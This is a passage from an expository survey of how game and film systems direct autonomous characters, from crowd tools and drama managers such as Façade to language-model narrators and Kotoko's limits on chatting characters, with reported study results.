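Film crowds can have this much autonomy because studios show only the runs they have approved and because shots are short. Jacka notes that most shots last only a few seconds and that directors like to adjust the crowd for each one, so the agents need no long-term plans and can even behave differently from one shot to the next.

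People can approve a crowd without noticing every fault. Jacka's expert thought he had met all the constraints in the robot battle, but he had missed two robots that ran into the scenery. *WebCrowds* (Silva, Knob and colleagues, 2022) presents one remedy, a tool that maps every agent's path and the density of the crowd after each run. The two robots would hardly matter in a film, since the audience would probably miss them too, but a player who walked up to them in a game would notice them.

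### CrowdDirector

A crowd in a live scene has no second take. Sun, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *CrowdDirector*, present a system that lets a user redirect a crowd while it is running by typing an instruction such as "The coffee machine is broken; redirect anyone waiting for a drink." It works in five steps:

1. A language model, Claude Haiku, turns the sentence into a structured request to disable drinking at that machine.
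2. Ordinary code, the scene validator, checks that the machine exists and offers drinks. It can accept the request in full or in part, or reject it because it is unsupported, is ambiguous or names something that isn't there.
3. The program stores the accepted request as a directive with a time limit, such as 60 updates.
4. At each update, a small neural network chooses an action for every agent from a list of at most 64 that the scene offers.
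5. The game engine moves the figures.

The language model runs only when the user gives or changes an instruction. The directive doesn't name any agents. It turns off drinks at the machine, turns them on in the lounge and makes the lounge more attractive, much as a designer of *The Sims* might raise the points that a fridge advertises. An agent who gets thirsty later will therefore also look for a drink somewhere other than the machine.

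Sun and colleagues trained the small network on generated scenes. For each possible action, they ran eight short simulations to estimate how well it would turn out. When an instruction was active, a language model also ranked the agent's three best actions, and they averaged this ranking with the simulation estimate to get the training target. The language model could change how attractive an action was but couldn't add a new one.

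The evaluation compared the system with handwritten rules and with a language model that controlled the whole crowd at every update. Fifteen volunteers judged which agents an instruction should affect and what those agents should do. A separate set of 100 scenarios specified which actions each instruction allowed and which it ruled out.

| | Handwritten rules | CrowdDirector | Language model at every update |
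|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the agents people chose (0 to 1) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Action matches people's preference | 23% | 61% | 67% |
| Acceptable responses | 31% | 48% | 57% |
| Prohibited responses | 37% | 21% | 22% |

CrowdDirector comes close to the language model and does far better than the rules, but about a fifth of its responses were ones the user had ruled out. The validator can't prevent this, because it checks whether the scene allows an instruction, not whether each agent follows it. If the user asks the crowd to keep away from a spill, a visitor may still walk through it.

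This partly reflects a design choice. The program removes impossible actions from an agent's list but leaves temporary hazards and broken machines on it, so that the network can learn to avoid them and return when they are safe. A developer who needed a guarantee could remove the forbidden action while the directive lasts. The visitor would then stay out of the spill, but he would be stuck if it covered the only way out.

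Following directives more closely didn't make the agents safer. The network's input normally marks the destination that a directive assigns. When Sun and colleagues retrained the network without this marker, agents chose people's preferred action only 28 per cent of the time, down from 61, but prohibited responses also fell slightly, from 21 to 17 per cent. When they instead removed the network's ability to pass information between connected agents, objects and events, prohibited responses rose to 34 per cent.

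In 83 per cent of cases, the validator's verdict on whether an instruction was feasible matched the volunteers' majority view. The language model's own verdicts matched that view less often, and the model tended to accept sensible-sounding instructions that named things missing from the scene. The sample was small, and the margins of error overlap.

CrowdDirector's clearest advantages over the language model are speed and price. With 20 agents, it takes about 20 milliseconds per update, compared with 3.9 seconds for the language model. A session with five instructions and 600 updates costs about 3 cents instead of $2.30. The language model also left some agents without an action in two thirds of its attempts with 30 agents, and in all of its attempts with 40 or more, because its answers ran past the length limit. CrowdDirector can update 5,000 agents in 3.2 seconds, but its training crowds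 had only 8 to 40 members, and nobody has tested whether larger crowds follow instructions as well.

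## Directors that intervene while a story unfolds

In CrowdDirector, a person types an instruction whenever the crowd should change course. A game played at home has nobody to do this, so designers have written programs that monitor the whole game and intervene when events drift away from what the designer wanted. Researchers call such a program a drama manager, or an experience manager if it also serves teaching and training. This section calls both "directors". *Interactive Narrative* (Riedl and Bulitko, 2013) traces the idea to Joseph Bates, who in 1992 proposed an all-seeing program without a body that would move a story forward.

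### The narrative paradox

Players want to do as they like, but a story needs events that build on one another and lead somewhere. Researchers call this conflict the narrative paradox. In *Emergent Narrative, Social Immersion and "Storification"* (2000), Aylett describes encountering this problem in a project that moved the Teletubbies, from the toddlers' television programme, into a virtual world. Television creators decide everything, down to the position of the camera, but a user in a virtual world can wander off and miss the one interesting thing that happens. Aylett later wrote, in *Interactive Drama in Real and Virtual Worlds* (2013), that participants need the freedom that an authored story denies them.

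Riedl and Bulitko give the example of someone who plays Hamlet and kills Claudius in the first act, which leaves the other characters with no script for what to do next. A writer can prepare for such choices by writing every version beforehand, as in books where the reader chooses which page to turn to. But with two options at each of ten points, and no branches that merge, she needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endings. And a user who makes the same choices twice gets an identical story, as Riedl (2006) points out.

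More flexible systems range from strong story to strong autonomy. Characters in a strong story system act only with the director's guidance and permission, while those in a strong autonomy system make their own decisions and have no information about the story. Most systems fall between the two. The townspeople of *Oblivion* were close to strong autonomy, except where a quest designer had moved a marker or written a script.

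Aylett bases her case for autonomy on the example of football. Two teams with opposite aims, a few rules and a time limit often produce a plot that nobody wrote, such as a late substitute scoring the winning goal. She concedes that many matches are boring, and that an expected story may not emerge.

The case for a director is that a character can't know what the story needs. Mateas and Stern argue in *Towards Integrating Plot and Character for Interactive Drama* (2000) that the right action for a character depends on everything that has happened so far and on where the plot is going. An autonomous character can act only on its own goals, its feelings and what it senses nearby. The soldiers in Massive had the same limitation.

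### Story beats in Façade

Some earlier researchers had combined the two approaches. They built fully autonomous characters and had a director occasionally give them a new goal. Mateas and Stern saw two faults in this. The story drifts between interventions because nobody is attending to it. A new goal also interacts with whatever the character is already doing, often causing surprising and unwanted behaviour. If two characters have to argue in a way that reveals a secret at the right moment, their author must arrange each one's private goals so that the secret happens to come out then.

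Their alternative became *Façade*, a short drama in which Grace and Trip, a couple whose marriage is falling apart, invite the player to their home. The player walks around the flat and types whatever she wants to say. *Integrating Plot, Character and Natural Language Processing in the Interactive Drama Façade* (Mateas and Stern, 2003) presents it as an attempt to get beyond branching stories.

The director works with values, which are properties of a person or relationship that can rise or fall, such as trust, love or hope. In the 2000 design, one scene has Grace confess that she loves the player, so its value is the love between them, which moves from low to high. Scenes consist of beats. A beat is the smallest unit that changes a value, roughly one action and one reaction. The director repeats these steps:

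1. It goes through the unused scenes, keeps those whose preconditions fit the present situation, and picks the one whose change in value best matches the planned arc of the plot.
2. It picks a beat from that scene in a similar way.
3. The beat supplies a joint plan with a part for each character, and Grace and Trip carry it out together.
4. Tests written into the beat determine whether it has succeeded or failed, which can depend on what the player did.
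5. The director updates the values and picks the next beat.

Suppose the scene needs the player and Grace to grow closer. One beat has Grace ask for the player's opinion of a painting, and another has Trip interrupt with drinks. If the player praises the painting, affection rises and a more intimate beat becomes available. If the player insults it, the painting beat fails, and the director has to raise affection some other way or move to another scene.

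The player therefore influences the plot through many small acts instead of a few obvious choices. Mateas and Stern planned for each performance to last 10 to 15 minutes and wanted players to need six or seven performances before they felt they had exhausted the story. They also planned for remarks unrelated to the plot. If the player asks the couple whether they ever go camping, the couple can answer, "We hate the outdoors".

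Grace and Trip have little autonomy, since the actions available to them change with every beat. This works for a short play in one flat, where everything should contribute to the story. It would work much less well for the 1,000 townspeople of *Oblivion*, because somebody has to write every beat.

### Scoring possible futures

A director for a larger world can leave the player alone most of the time and intervene only at important moments. Search-based drama management chooses its interventions much as a chess program chooses moves. Bates proposed the method and Peter Weyhrauch developed it in 1997. In *Search-Based Drama Management in the Interactive Fiction Anchorhead*, Nelson and Mateas (2005) tried it on part of a text game in which a woman explores a sinister town where her husband has inherited a mansion.

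The author first lists the plot points, meaning the events that matter to the story, and the order in which they can occur. The player can open a safe, for example, only after she has found both the safe and its combination. The author also lists what the director may do:

- It can cause a plot point, for instance by having a vagrant start talking about his past.
- It can give a hint that makes a plot point more likely.
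- It can deny a plot point for a while and allow it again later.
- It can deny a plot point permanently, as when it turns the bookcase that hides the safe into an ordinary bookcase.
- It can end the game.

Finally, the author writes an evaluation function, which gives any complete story a score. Nelson and Mateas used seven features, each scored from 0 to 1 and multiplied by a weight:

quality = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₇f₇

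Three features reward coherence: one favours successive events that happen in the same place, another favours successive events that belong to the same train of thought, and the third favours events that earlier ones gave the player a reason to pursue. Two more favour stories that mix subplots at the start and focus on a single one near the end. The last two rate the director itself. "Choices" counts how many plot points could have come next at each moment, and "manipulativity" penalises interventions that the player is likely to notice.

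After every plot point, the director looks ahead. Nelson and Mateas (2008), in *Another Look at Search-Based Drama Management*, explain the calculation, which has the name expectimax because it alternates between an expected value and a maximum:

value now = max over a of Σ P(p | a) × value after p

Here a is an intervention, which can be doing nothing, and p is a plot point that the player might trigger next. The director assigns equal probability to every available plot point, except that a hint makes one more likely.

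Take an invented moment with three plot points available. If the player finds the safe next, the story will probably score 0.8 for coherence, and if she does either of the other two things it will score 0.5. With no intervention, the expected score is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.6. A hint that makes the safe three times as likely as each alternative raises it to 0.68. Causing the discovery gives 0.8. To keep the sum short, merge the two features that rate the director into a single score for a light touch: 1 for doing nothing, 0.9 for the hint and 0 for forcing the event. The best intervention then depends on the weight of that score:

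| Weight of a light touch | Do nothing | Hint at the safe | Cause the discovery | Director's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.76 | Cause it |
| 15% | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.68 | Hint |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 | Do nothing |

Nelson and Mateas found a similar effect in *Anchorhead*. When "choices" made up 15 per cent of the total weight, the director intervened about 15 times in a story of 16 plot points, so the player decided almost nothing. At 50 per cent, it intervened about five times. The author can therefore set how much freedom players get by adjusting this one weight, as the designers of *F.E.A.R.* could change a soldier's habits by adjusting the cost of an action.

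Finding the best intervention is harder than defining it, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the length of the story. Weyhrauch avoided searching them all by looking one step ahead and then sampling random endings. In his small detective story, the average directed story scored better than 97 per cent of undirected ones, but in *Anchorhead* the same method produced an average score better than only 64 per cent. When Nelson and Mateas gave the director the power to cause, deny or re-allow every plot point, the stories were worse than with no director.

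The shortcut fails because it evaluates each intervention as if it were the last. Denying a plot point for a while helps only if the director allows it again at a good moment, and a search that looks one step ahead can't plan both moves. In their 2008 paper, Nelson and Mateas got much better results by doing a larger search before the game and storing the answers. All these scores come from simulated players and the author's own evaluation function, so they measure how well the director satisfied the author's taste, not whether people enjoyed the result.

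### Absorbing or blocking a disruptive act

Plan-based mediation starts from a particular story. The director holds a plan for the whole plot, made of actions with preconditions and effects, like the soldiers' plans in *F.E.A.R.* The plan also records which facts each future step depends on. When the player tries to do something, the director checks whether the act would make one of those facts false.

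The dead skooma dealer from *Oblivion* shows how this could work. Suppose the plan has three steps: the player finds the dealer, he tells her who supplies him, and she confronts the supplier. The dealer must be alive for the second step. If the player aims an arrow at him before he has talked, she threatens the plan, and the director can respond in two ways, which Riedl and Bulitko call intervention and accommodation.

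In intervention, the director makes the attempt to kill the dealer fail. The arrow misses, the gun jams, or another character walks up and interrupts. In accommodation, the director lets the dealer die and makes a new plan. Another dealer can take over his role, or the player can find the supplier's name in the dead dealer's pocket.

If the player shoots the dealer after he has talked, no later step needs him, so the director lets him die. The director also ignores anything that doesn't affect the plan, such as a quarrel between two farmers. Mediation therefore restricts the player less than making the dealer immortal throughout the game would. The same check could have caught the addicts who killed him in testing.

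Accommodation gives the player more freedom, but the director has to find another good story, and Riedl and Bulitko describe automatic story generation as an open research question. If the director can't find one, it has to block the act or let the plot fail. Even a successful new plan may lose something. For example, a stranger who takes over the dealer's lines can give the player the supplier's name, but the stranger has no history with the player.

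### Pressure in Left 4 Dead

Some directors control pacing instead of protecting a plot. In *Left 4 Dead* (2008), a cooperative shooter from the American studio Valve, four survivors fight through crowds of infected people. The game's director estimates how stressed each player is. The estimate rises with events such as injuries and close fights, and falls when things are quiet. The director sends enemies until stress peaks, holds the crowds back while the players recover, and then builds the pressure again.

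Suppose the director stops at 100 points of stress and starts again at 20, and stress falls by two points a second in a lull. A team that reaches 100 then gets 40 seconds of rest. A weaker team reaches 100 sooner and spends more of the game resting, without anyone choosing an easier setting.

The director sets when and where enemies arrive and how many there are, and each one then finds its own way to the players and attacks. This division works because the enemies are interchangeable. No plot depends on a particular one surviving, and a designer can alternate tension and relief without knowing which enemy will attack which player.

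The four directors thus have different powers:

| Director | What it can change | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| *Façade* | What Grace and Trip try to do together, and when | What the player says and does |
| Search-based | The world, what characters bring up, and when plot points become possible | The player's choice among the plot points still open |
| Plan-based mediation | The rest of the plot, or the success of a single act | Any act that doesn't threaten the plan |
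| *Left 4 Dead* | The timing, place and number of attacks | How each enemy fights |

### Language models as directors

All four directors work with material prepared in advance, such as beats, plot points or types of enemy. If players can type anything and characters can answer anything, players will soon go beyond that material. Several recent systems therefore use a language model for the director as well as the characters.

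*Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues, 2026) describes IBSEN as a system in which director agents coordinate actor agents and reschedule the plot when the player intervenes. According to *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026), StoryVerse repeatedly plans its narrative to reconcile the author's intentions with the characters' autonomous actions. This resembles accommodation, with a language model involved in the replanning.

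In *OPEN-THEATRE*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to divide the work of playing the characters and advancing the plot. A writer supplies a script of scenes, each with a background, a motivation for every character and a series of plot objectives. In the simplest design, one model does all the work. In the director-actor design, a director guides a separate model for each character. The paper also introduced a compromise in which the director guides a single "global actor" that decides for the whole cast.

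They tested the designs on stories adapted from *Detective Conan*, *Harry Potter* and *Romeo and Juliet*. Language models with ten different personalities, from cooperative to aggressive, stood in for players, and GPT-4o rated the transcripts from 1 to 5. These are the results with the toolkit's memory system switched on:

| | One model for everything | Director and separate actors | Director and one global actor |
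|---|---|---|---|
| Characters stay in character | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Characters coordinate | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Story follows the plot | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Story stays coherent | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Seconds per turn | 16.8 | 40.6 | 25.0 |

These scores reflect the old division between the two camps. Separate actors stay in character best but are worst at coordinating and following the plot, while a single model follows the plot best but makes the characters less distinct. The global actor comes close to the better of the two scores on every measure of quality. But one language model's ratings of others are weak evidence of what an audience would think, and differences of a few tenths may mean little. Even the fastest design takes about 17 seconds a turn, which is slow for a conversation.

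### Keeping the facts outside the model

A director built only from a language model has to infer the state of the world from the conversation. Hybrid systems store that state explicitly and update it with ordinary code. In the platform by Clerc and colleagues, facts are stored in three parts, as in "wolf, in, forest". Actions and events have preconditions and effects, as in *F.E.A.R.*, and the effects add or delete facts.

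If the player's command matches no existing action, a language model writes a new one, including its preconditions and effects. The system can therefore handle acts that the author never imagined, but it is only as consistent as the new definitions. For example, if the model writes an action that lets the hunter shoot the wolf but omits the requirement for a gun, the code will let an unarmed hunter shoot.

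Clerc and colleagues tested three directors on a version of *Little Red Riding Hood* in which the player is the hunter. If the hunter kills the wolf too early, later events become impossible and the story can get stuck. The first director accepts most actions and occasionally triggers a random event. The second does the same until nothing more can happen, then searches for a series of new events that would lead to the ending. The third lets every character act once each turn, using a language model that is given the character's personality and motives.

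They ran 100 sessions with each director, with GPT-5 mini as the player. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| | Open | Open with repair | Autonomous characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's proposals carried out unchanged | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Author's plot preserved | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Story keeps working | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Repair raised the share of stories that reached the ending from 52 to 80 per cent, but the player had less say. With autonomous characters, the score for keeping to the author's plot was only 0.04. That score is harsh, because every newly invented event lowers it, even one that suits the story. It still shows that very little of a planned story survives when nobody is responsible for it.

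The player had the most freedom when the characters were autonomous, because their actions added to the player's own instead of replacing them. So independent characters don't necessarily limit the player, and a strong director isn't the only threat to an author's plot.

*Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (Clerc, Sallak and colleagues, 2026) tested stricter directors on the same story. An open director accepted 49 per cent of the player's proposals, and 41 per cent of its stories reached the ending. A director that allowed only actions from the author's list accepted 11 per cent of proposals, and 88 per cent of its stories reached the ending. A third director also blocked any act that would lead to a dead end. This guarantees that the story never gets stuck, much as an invariant can guarantee a way out of every occupied room. As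 a result, however, the director's own events made up 83 per cent of what happened.

### Do language models keep to the script?

The largest test of a language model as director comes from Ma and colleagues. They turned the synopses of 100 films into interactive stories, each with three parts. The first is a list of facts that are true at the start, about 17 per story. The second is a sequence of about 15 plot steps. The third is a set of about 12 commitments, which come in three types:

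- An invariant must stay true during part of the story, such as "the player remains undercover until exposed".
- An ordering rule requires one event to come before another, such as an alliance before a betrayal.
- An achievement is something that has to happen, such as the player getting hold of the evidence.

A language model then narrates the story and speaks for everyone in it except the player. Another model plays a difficult but plausible player, who tries to skip ahead or accuses people without evidence. This player sees only what her character could see. In *Iron Man*, she might announce at the start that she puts on her armour and flies away, before anyone has built it. The narrator may refuse or redirect such an act, but must acknowledge it and explain the outcome.

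After every reply, a third model checks for contradictions and, if it finds none, updates the list of facts. A contradiction, a broken commitment, or a reply that ignores what the player did ends the run. Otherwise, the story continues until it has met all its achievements or reached 100 turns.

Six models each narrated all 100 films. GPT-5.2 was the best at avoiding errors, with 42 per cent of its stories still intact after 20 turns. Only 3.5 per cent of the 600 runs lasted 100 turns, and very few met every achievement.

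| Narrator | Average turns | Share of the plot covered | Runs with a contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 10% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.8 | 11% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 13% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15% | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.9 | 12% | 65% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 | 10% | 66% |

A small error rate is enough to ruin a long story. If the chance of an error is the same at every turn, a survival rate of 42 per cent over 20 turns means an error rate of about 4 per cent per turn:

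1 − 0.42^(1/20) ≈ 0.04

At that rate, about 1 per cent of stories would last 100 turns. For 90 per cent to last that long, the narrator's error rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand turns.

Survival time can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 lasted twice as long as DeepSeek-V3.2 but covered less of the plot, so part of its success came from moving slowly. In *Iron Man* it survived 73 turns and completed only one of 13 plot steps. A human author narrating the same film against the difficult player completed all 13 in 19 turns without a contradiction. That was one person and one film, but it shows that the task is possible.

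The difficult player explains only part of the failure. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a cooperative player, its average run rose from 22 to 46 turns, and the number of runs that reached the limit rose from three to 19. Yet most runs still ended in an error, and none met all the achievements. A memory system built on the same model cut the share of runs with broken commitments from 26 to 4 per cent, but the share in which the narrator ignored the player rose from 13 to 38 per cent, probably because the system's summaries left out details of what she had done.

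The test is strict, since one error ends a run. In an *Indiana Jones* story, a narrator failed because an inflated raft was later flat. Many players would overlook that, so a 42 per cent survival rate doesn't mean that the other 58 per cent of stories were unplayable. The checking seems sound, since human experts who reviewed 100 results for GPT-4o mini disputed only four. Newer models than those tested may well do better.

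Ma and colleagues suggest that a model tends to go along with a player who insists on something false, much as the Smallville agents were too agreeable. If the only key is inside a locked room and the player says she took it yesterday, an agreeable director gives her the key and breaks the plot. A hybrid system would check where the key is and keep the door locked, although the model could still describe the door as open.

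### How visible the director is

The usual objection to directors is that they make characters seem less like people with their own purposes, which defeats the point of giving them autonomy. A player who notices that her gun jams whenever she aims at an important character realizes that the program is designed to protect the plot. Riedl, Stern and colleagues use the word "coerce" to describe what an experience manager does to a participant. Riedl and Bulitko therefore hold that players should be unaware of both the director and its interventions.

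Defenders reply that light and indirect interventions go unnoticed. This is plausible for changes to things the player hasn't seen yet. She will notice if a safe disappears after she has found it, but not if she never knew it was there. Nelson and Mateas also observe that interventions are easiest to disguise when they involve characters, who can plausibly start a conversation at any time. If a vagrant mentions a key, for example, the player may just think he is talkative.

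The number of interventions also matters, because each one gives the player another chance to notice the director, just as each film take gives another chance of a usable shot. If a player has an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing each intervention, the chance of noticing at least one is 41 per cent after five interventions and 79 per cent after 15. In a long game, even subtle interventions need to be rare.

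The *Anchorhead* experiments cannot show how likely real players are to notice an intervention, because the author decided how noticeable each one was and the simulated players could not become suspicious. Clerc, Sallak and colleagues cite some indirect evidence from earlier work on stories led by a human, in which players tended to report more freedom when the story had more structure. That counts against the idea that any guidance feels like a restriction, though a skilled leader may have been good at providing both structure and freedom.

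A director can take away a player's freedom without her noticing. Other researchers had criticised search-based directors for forcing the same best story on everyone, and proposed aiming for a range of stories instead. Nelson and Mateas replied that such a system might just choose at random which story to force on the player. She would see variety and feel free, but nothing she did would affect the outcome. They proposed giving her choices more weight in the evaluation function, which protects her actual influence whether or not she notices the director.

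A director doesn't always have to be hidden from players. *Left 4 Dead* players can know that a program controls the supply of enemies and still accept it, because it doesn't undo anything they do. Players find it much harder to excuse a director that blocks their actions. A player may put a single jammed gun down to bad luck, but if she reloads her saved game and the gun jams again at the same moment, she will know that she could never have hit her target.

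## Limits on language-model characters in a live game

Most of the directors described so far manage one story for one player. A live social game has many players at once and no plot to protect, so that kind of director would have no goal. The company Kotoko AI runs such a game. Each character belongs to a player who is online at the time. The characters chat and act on their own in shared rooms, and their owners watch or step in.

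*Bounded Autonomy* describes what happened when the company's researchers gave these characters a lot of freedom. Some fixated on one idea, and others tried actions that were inappropriate or that the game could not carry out. The rest of the room reacted, so the problems spread. Players ended up either managing every move or giving up on control. The team therefore limited how long characters can keep answering each other and which actions the game will carry out, and gave owners a way to nudge a character without taking it over.

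Every 40 seconds, or sooner if something happens to a character, the server sends the state of the room and its recent history to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model returns an action and a line of dialogue. Ordinary code decides what the character responds to: first its owner's input, then what other characters have said or done to it, then an idea of its own.

### How common such limits are

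Mian and colleagues counted the controls in the 42 papers they reviewed:

| Control | Papers |
|---|---|
| Prompt templates, which tell the model who the character is and how to behave | 38 |
| Rules about the model's output | 27 |
| Adjustable settings, such as sliders and weights | 25 |
| Caps on how much a character may say or do | 3 |
| Safety filters or guardrails that run during play | 2 |

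Nearly everyone relies on written instructions, which are easy to write but work poorly against players who try to break them. Few use caps and filters, which work whether or not the model follows its instructions.

Few of these researchers needed a way to stop characters from talking to each other forever, because only two of the reviewed designs have characters that communicate among themselves. All of the designs assume a single player. The search for papers ended in February 2026, two months before the Kotoko team published its system, so newer work may have begun to address these gaps.

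### Replies that trigger replies

A language model produces an answer whenever the harness calls it. If a smith greets a baker, the baker replies, the smith replies in turn, and the exchange continues until something stops the calls. With five characters in a room, others can join in.

Kotoko's code gives every event a number, s. An act that a character starts by itself has the number 1, a reply to it has 2, a reply to that reply has 3, and so on. The probability that a character answers an event falls as the number rises:

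P(s) = max(0, 1 − 0.2(s − 1))

A character always answers an event numbered 1. It answers a first reply 80 per cent of the time, the next reply 60 per cent, then 40, then 20, and it never answers an event numbered 6. If each event gets at most one reply, the average chain reaches a depth of

1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 3.5

One chain in five ends after the first reply, and about one in 26 reaches the maximum of 6.

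Desertion in the film battle followed similar arithmetic, with r as the number of comrades each deserter drew away. In a conversation where every reply brings another, r is 1, so the chain doesn't end on its own. The formula lowers r at each step to zero, and Kotoko's developers set r directly instead of discovering it from a run.

The formula limits how deep a chain of replies can go, but not how many characters can answer each event. If all four other characters in a room of five considered answering every event, a single remark would produce about 136 replies on average before the chain ended. Two other rules make this unlikely. A character that could answer several others picks the one it has the strongest relationship with, and only its owner can interrupt it while it is talking.

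The researchers tested the formula with five characters at a party. They made one character start a debate with another and let the room run, with a safety stop at a depth of 10. They did this 20 times with the formula and 20 times without it:

| | Without the formula | With the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that hit the safety stop | 20 | 0 |
| Average depth | 10 | 4.4 |
| Range of depths | 10 | 2 to 6 |
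| Share of acts that characters started themselves | 0.615 | 0.773 |

They then repeated the comparison in five set-ups, with different pairs of characters and once with a friendly opening instead of a debate. All 50 runs with the formula ended on their own, while all 50 without it ran until the stop.

The average depth of 4.4 is higher than the 3.5 that the formula gives for a single chain, probably because characters also started conversations of their own, so each trial had several chains and the deepest one set the result. The longest of three independent chains would average 4.4.

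The difference between the two conditions was largely predictable, because without the formula nothing in the code made a reply less likely as a chain grew, and with it no chain could pass 6. The test shows that the mechanism works in a running room, but not that it works better than a simpler one. The researchers did not try stopping every chain after a fixed number of replies, or having the model judge when a conversation is over. They point out that random endings make conversations vary in length, which a fixed stop would not, but they did not ask players whether the endings seemed natural. The formula also takes no account of what the characters are saying, so if the carter asks the baker for half the loaf, the chain may end there and the baker will seem to have ignored him.

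### Why a limit produced more initiative

The formula restricts characters, yet the share of acts they started themselves rose by about a quarter. This could happen because characters reply to others before acting on their own ideas. A baker who always has somebody to answer, for example, never lights the oven. When the chain of replies ends, he can do something he chose himself.

The characters took more initiative after the developers added a control. This is consistent with the view in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that autonomy grows only when outside direction weakens, because much of the direction each character received came from the other characters, and the formula weakened their demands. A time limit on speeches at a meeting has a similar effect, since it stops each speaker sooner and lets more people raise a subject.

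The share of acts that characters start themselves can also rise when they start no more acts than before. If they start 16 acts and give 10 replies, the share is 0.615. If they give only five replies, it rises to 0.76. *Bounded Autonomy* reports the shares but not the number of acts. The researchers conclude that the formula gives characters room for spontaneous behaviour. The order of priorities makes that plausible, but shorter chains of replies alone could have produced much of the increase.

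The measure also leaves out a kind of autonomy, the choice of what to say, which a character has when it answers a question and loses when the code keeps it silent. The increase was in initiative, and at some setting the characters would have plenty of initiative but no longer hold a conversation. At a decay of 1 instead of 0.2, every chain would end after one reply.

### Matching intentions to 378 behaviours

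Like the Sims, Kotoko's characters can perform only the actions on a fixed list. Kotoko's list has 378 entries, each combining an animation with whatever else the action needs, such as movement, dialogue or a change in a relationship. The model may word its choice slightly differently from the list, so the code needs a way to match that wording to the right entry.

A small, separate language model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. The code then compares two phrases by the angle between their embeddings:

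similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the lengths of the two vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. If "smile" were (3, 4) and "grin" were (4, 3), the similarity would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have no relation.

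Grounding an action takes these steps:

1. The code picks the right part of the list. An act towards somebody else combines a behaviour with speech and a gesture without speech. An act that a character performs alone comes from a third, shorter list.
2. It removes behaviours that contradict the character's mood. A happy character cannot choose anything marked as sad or angry.
3. It finds the entry most similar to the model's phrase.
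4. If the similarity is too low, it carries out a safe default action instead.

The second step prevents some jarring scenes but also rules out mixed feelings, such as a happy character expressing sorrow at a friend's bad news.

The researchers wrote 100 intentions to test the matching, and a human judge decided whether each result was a reasonable way to carry out the intention:

| Part of the list | Behaviours | Intentions tested | Best match reasonable | Reasonable match in the top three |
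|---|---|---|---|---|
| With speech | 258 | 45 | 87% | 96% |
| Acts performed alone | 30 | 25 | 84% | 84% |
| Gestures without speech | 90 | 30 | 63% | 77% |

In most of the errors with speech, the intention was matched to a related action. "Comfort a friend who seems sad", for instance, was matched to expressing sadness. The judging may have been generous. In the published examples, the judge accepted "Express disagreement/disapproval" as a reasonable match for an intention to agree with somebody, and "Teach Knowledge" for an intention to ask about someone's dreams. If both count as errors, the score falls from 87 to 82 per cent.

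For acts performed alone, the matching was correct for every act the character could do. All four errors came from impossible requests, such as flying or breathing fire, which the researchers had included to test the safe default. The default caught only the request to teleport, which scored 0.25, below the threshold of 0.3. The other three scored high enough that the character performed a different act.

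Raising the threshold would not solve this. The intention "blow a kiss" matched the gesture of running a thumb across the other character's lips with a similarity of 0.71, and the judge rejected the match. "Read a book quietly" correctly matched "Read a book" at only 0.63, so a threshold high enough to block the first match would also block the second. Similarity measures how close two phrases are in meaning, and an unwelcome gesture can be very close in meaning to a welcome one.

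### When a shorter list gives worse matches

Some of the gesture matches were embarrassingly wrong. The system matched a warm smile to an intimate gesture, a pat on the shoulder to a touch on the neck, and "Take a photo with them" to an entry for photographing the other character naked. The researchers suspected that the explicit entries were causing the problem, so they removed the 20 most explicit of the 90 gestures and ran the same 30 intentions again, but the share of reasonable matches fell from 63 to 53 per cent.

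Only seven of the 30 matches changed. Some of the removed entries involved grabbing another character's body, and the judge had accepted them as ways to "push them away forcefully" or "grab their arm to stop them". In their place, the code chose the next most similar entries, which were milder but still intimate gestures and fitted less well. The code always picks the most similar entry left, and many gestures that involve touch are similar to one another, however explicit they are.

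The drop is three intentions out of 30, so its exact size means little, but the lack of improvement is more informative. Removing an entry guarantees that no character will perform it, which matters a great deal to a company that must keep its game suitable for players, but it doesn't make the remaining choices fit. The planner in *F.E.A.R.* could detect when no remaining action would achieve a goal. Kotoko's code can detect that no remaining gesture is a shove only if the similarity falls below the threshold. Adding an ordinary shove to the list would probably help more than deleting anything. The researchers suggest first choosing a broad family of gestures and then searching only within it.

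They expect these scores to be too high, because they wrote the intentions with the list in mind. But the scores may also be too low in one respect. When a character in the game acts towards another, the language model first picks entries from the list, so the matching code should usually receive wording closer to an entry than the test phrases were. Gestures also matter less than speech, because they only accompany it and characters sometimes leave them out. Still, a character who says something kind while touching another's neck will alarm the other player, and a better language model would not prevent this if the matching code stayed the same.

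### Whispers from the owner

Owners can influence their characters by typing a short phrase, which the game calls a whisper. If an owner types "compliment their recent achievement", the game sends the language model that phrase along with the situation in the room. The model still chooses the behaviour and writes the line. This is soft steering, like the arrows a soldier in Massive could leave on the ground when an enemy appeared.

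When a whisper is about something the character should do alone, the code skips the language model and matches the phrase directly to one of the 30 solo behaviours. The character has no chance to interpret it, so this kind of whisper is closer to a command that sometimes goes wrong.

The researchers wrote 30 whispers, and one person judged the results:

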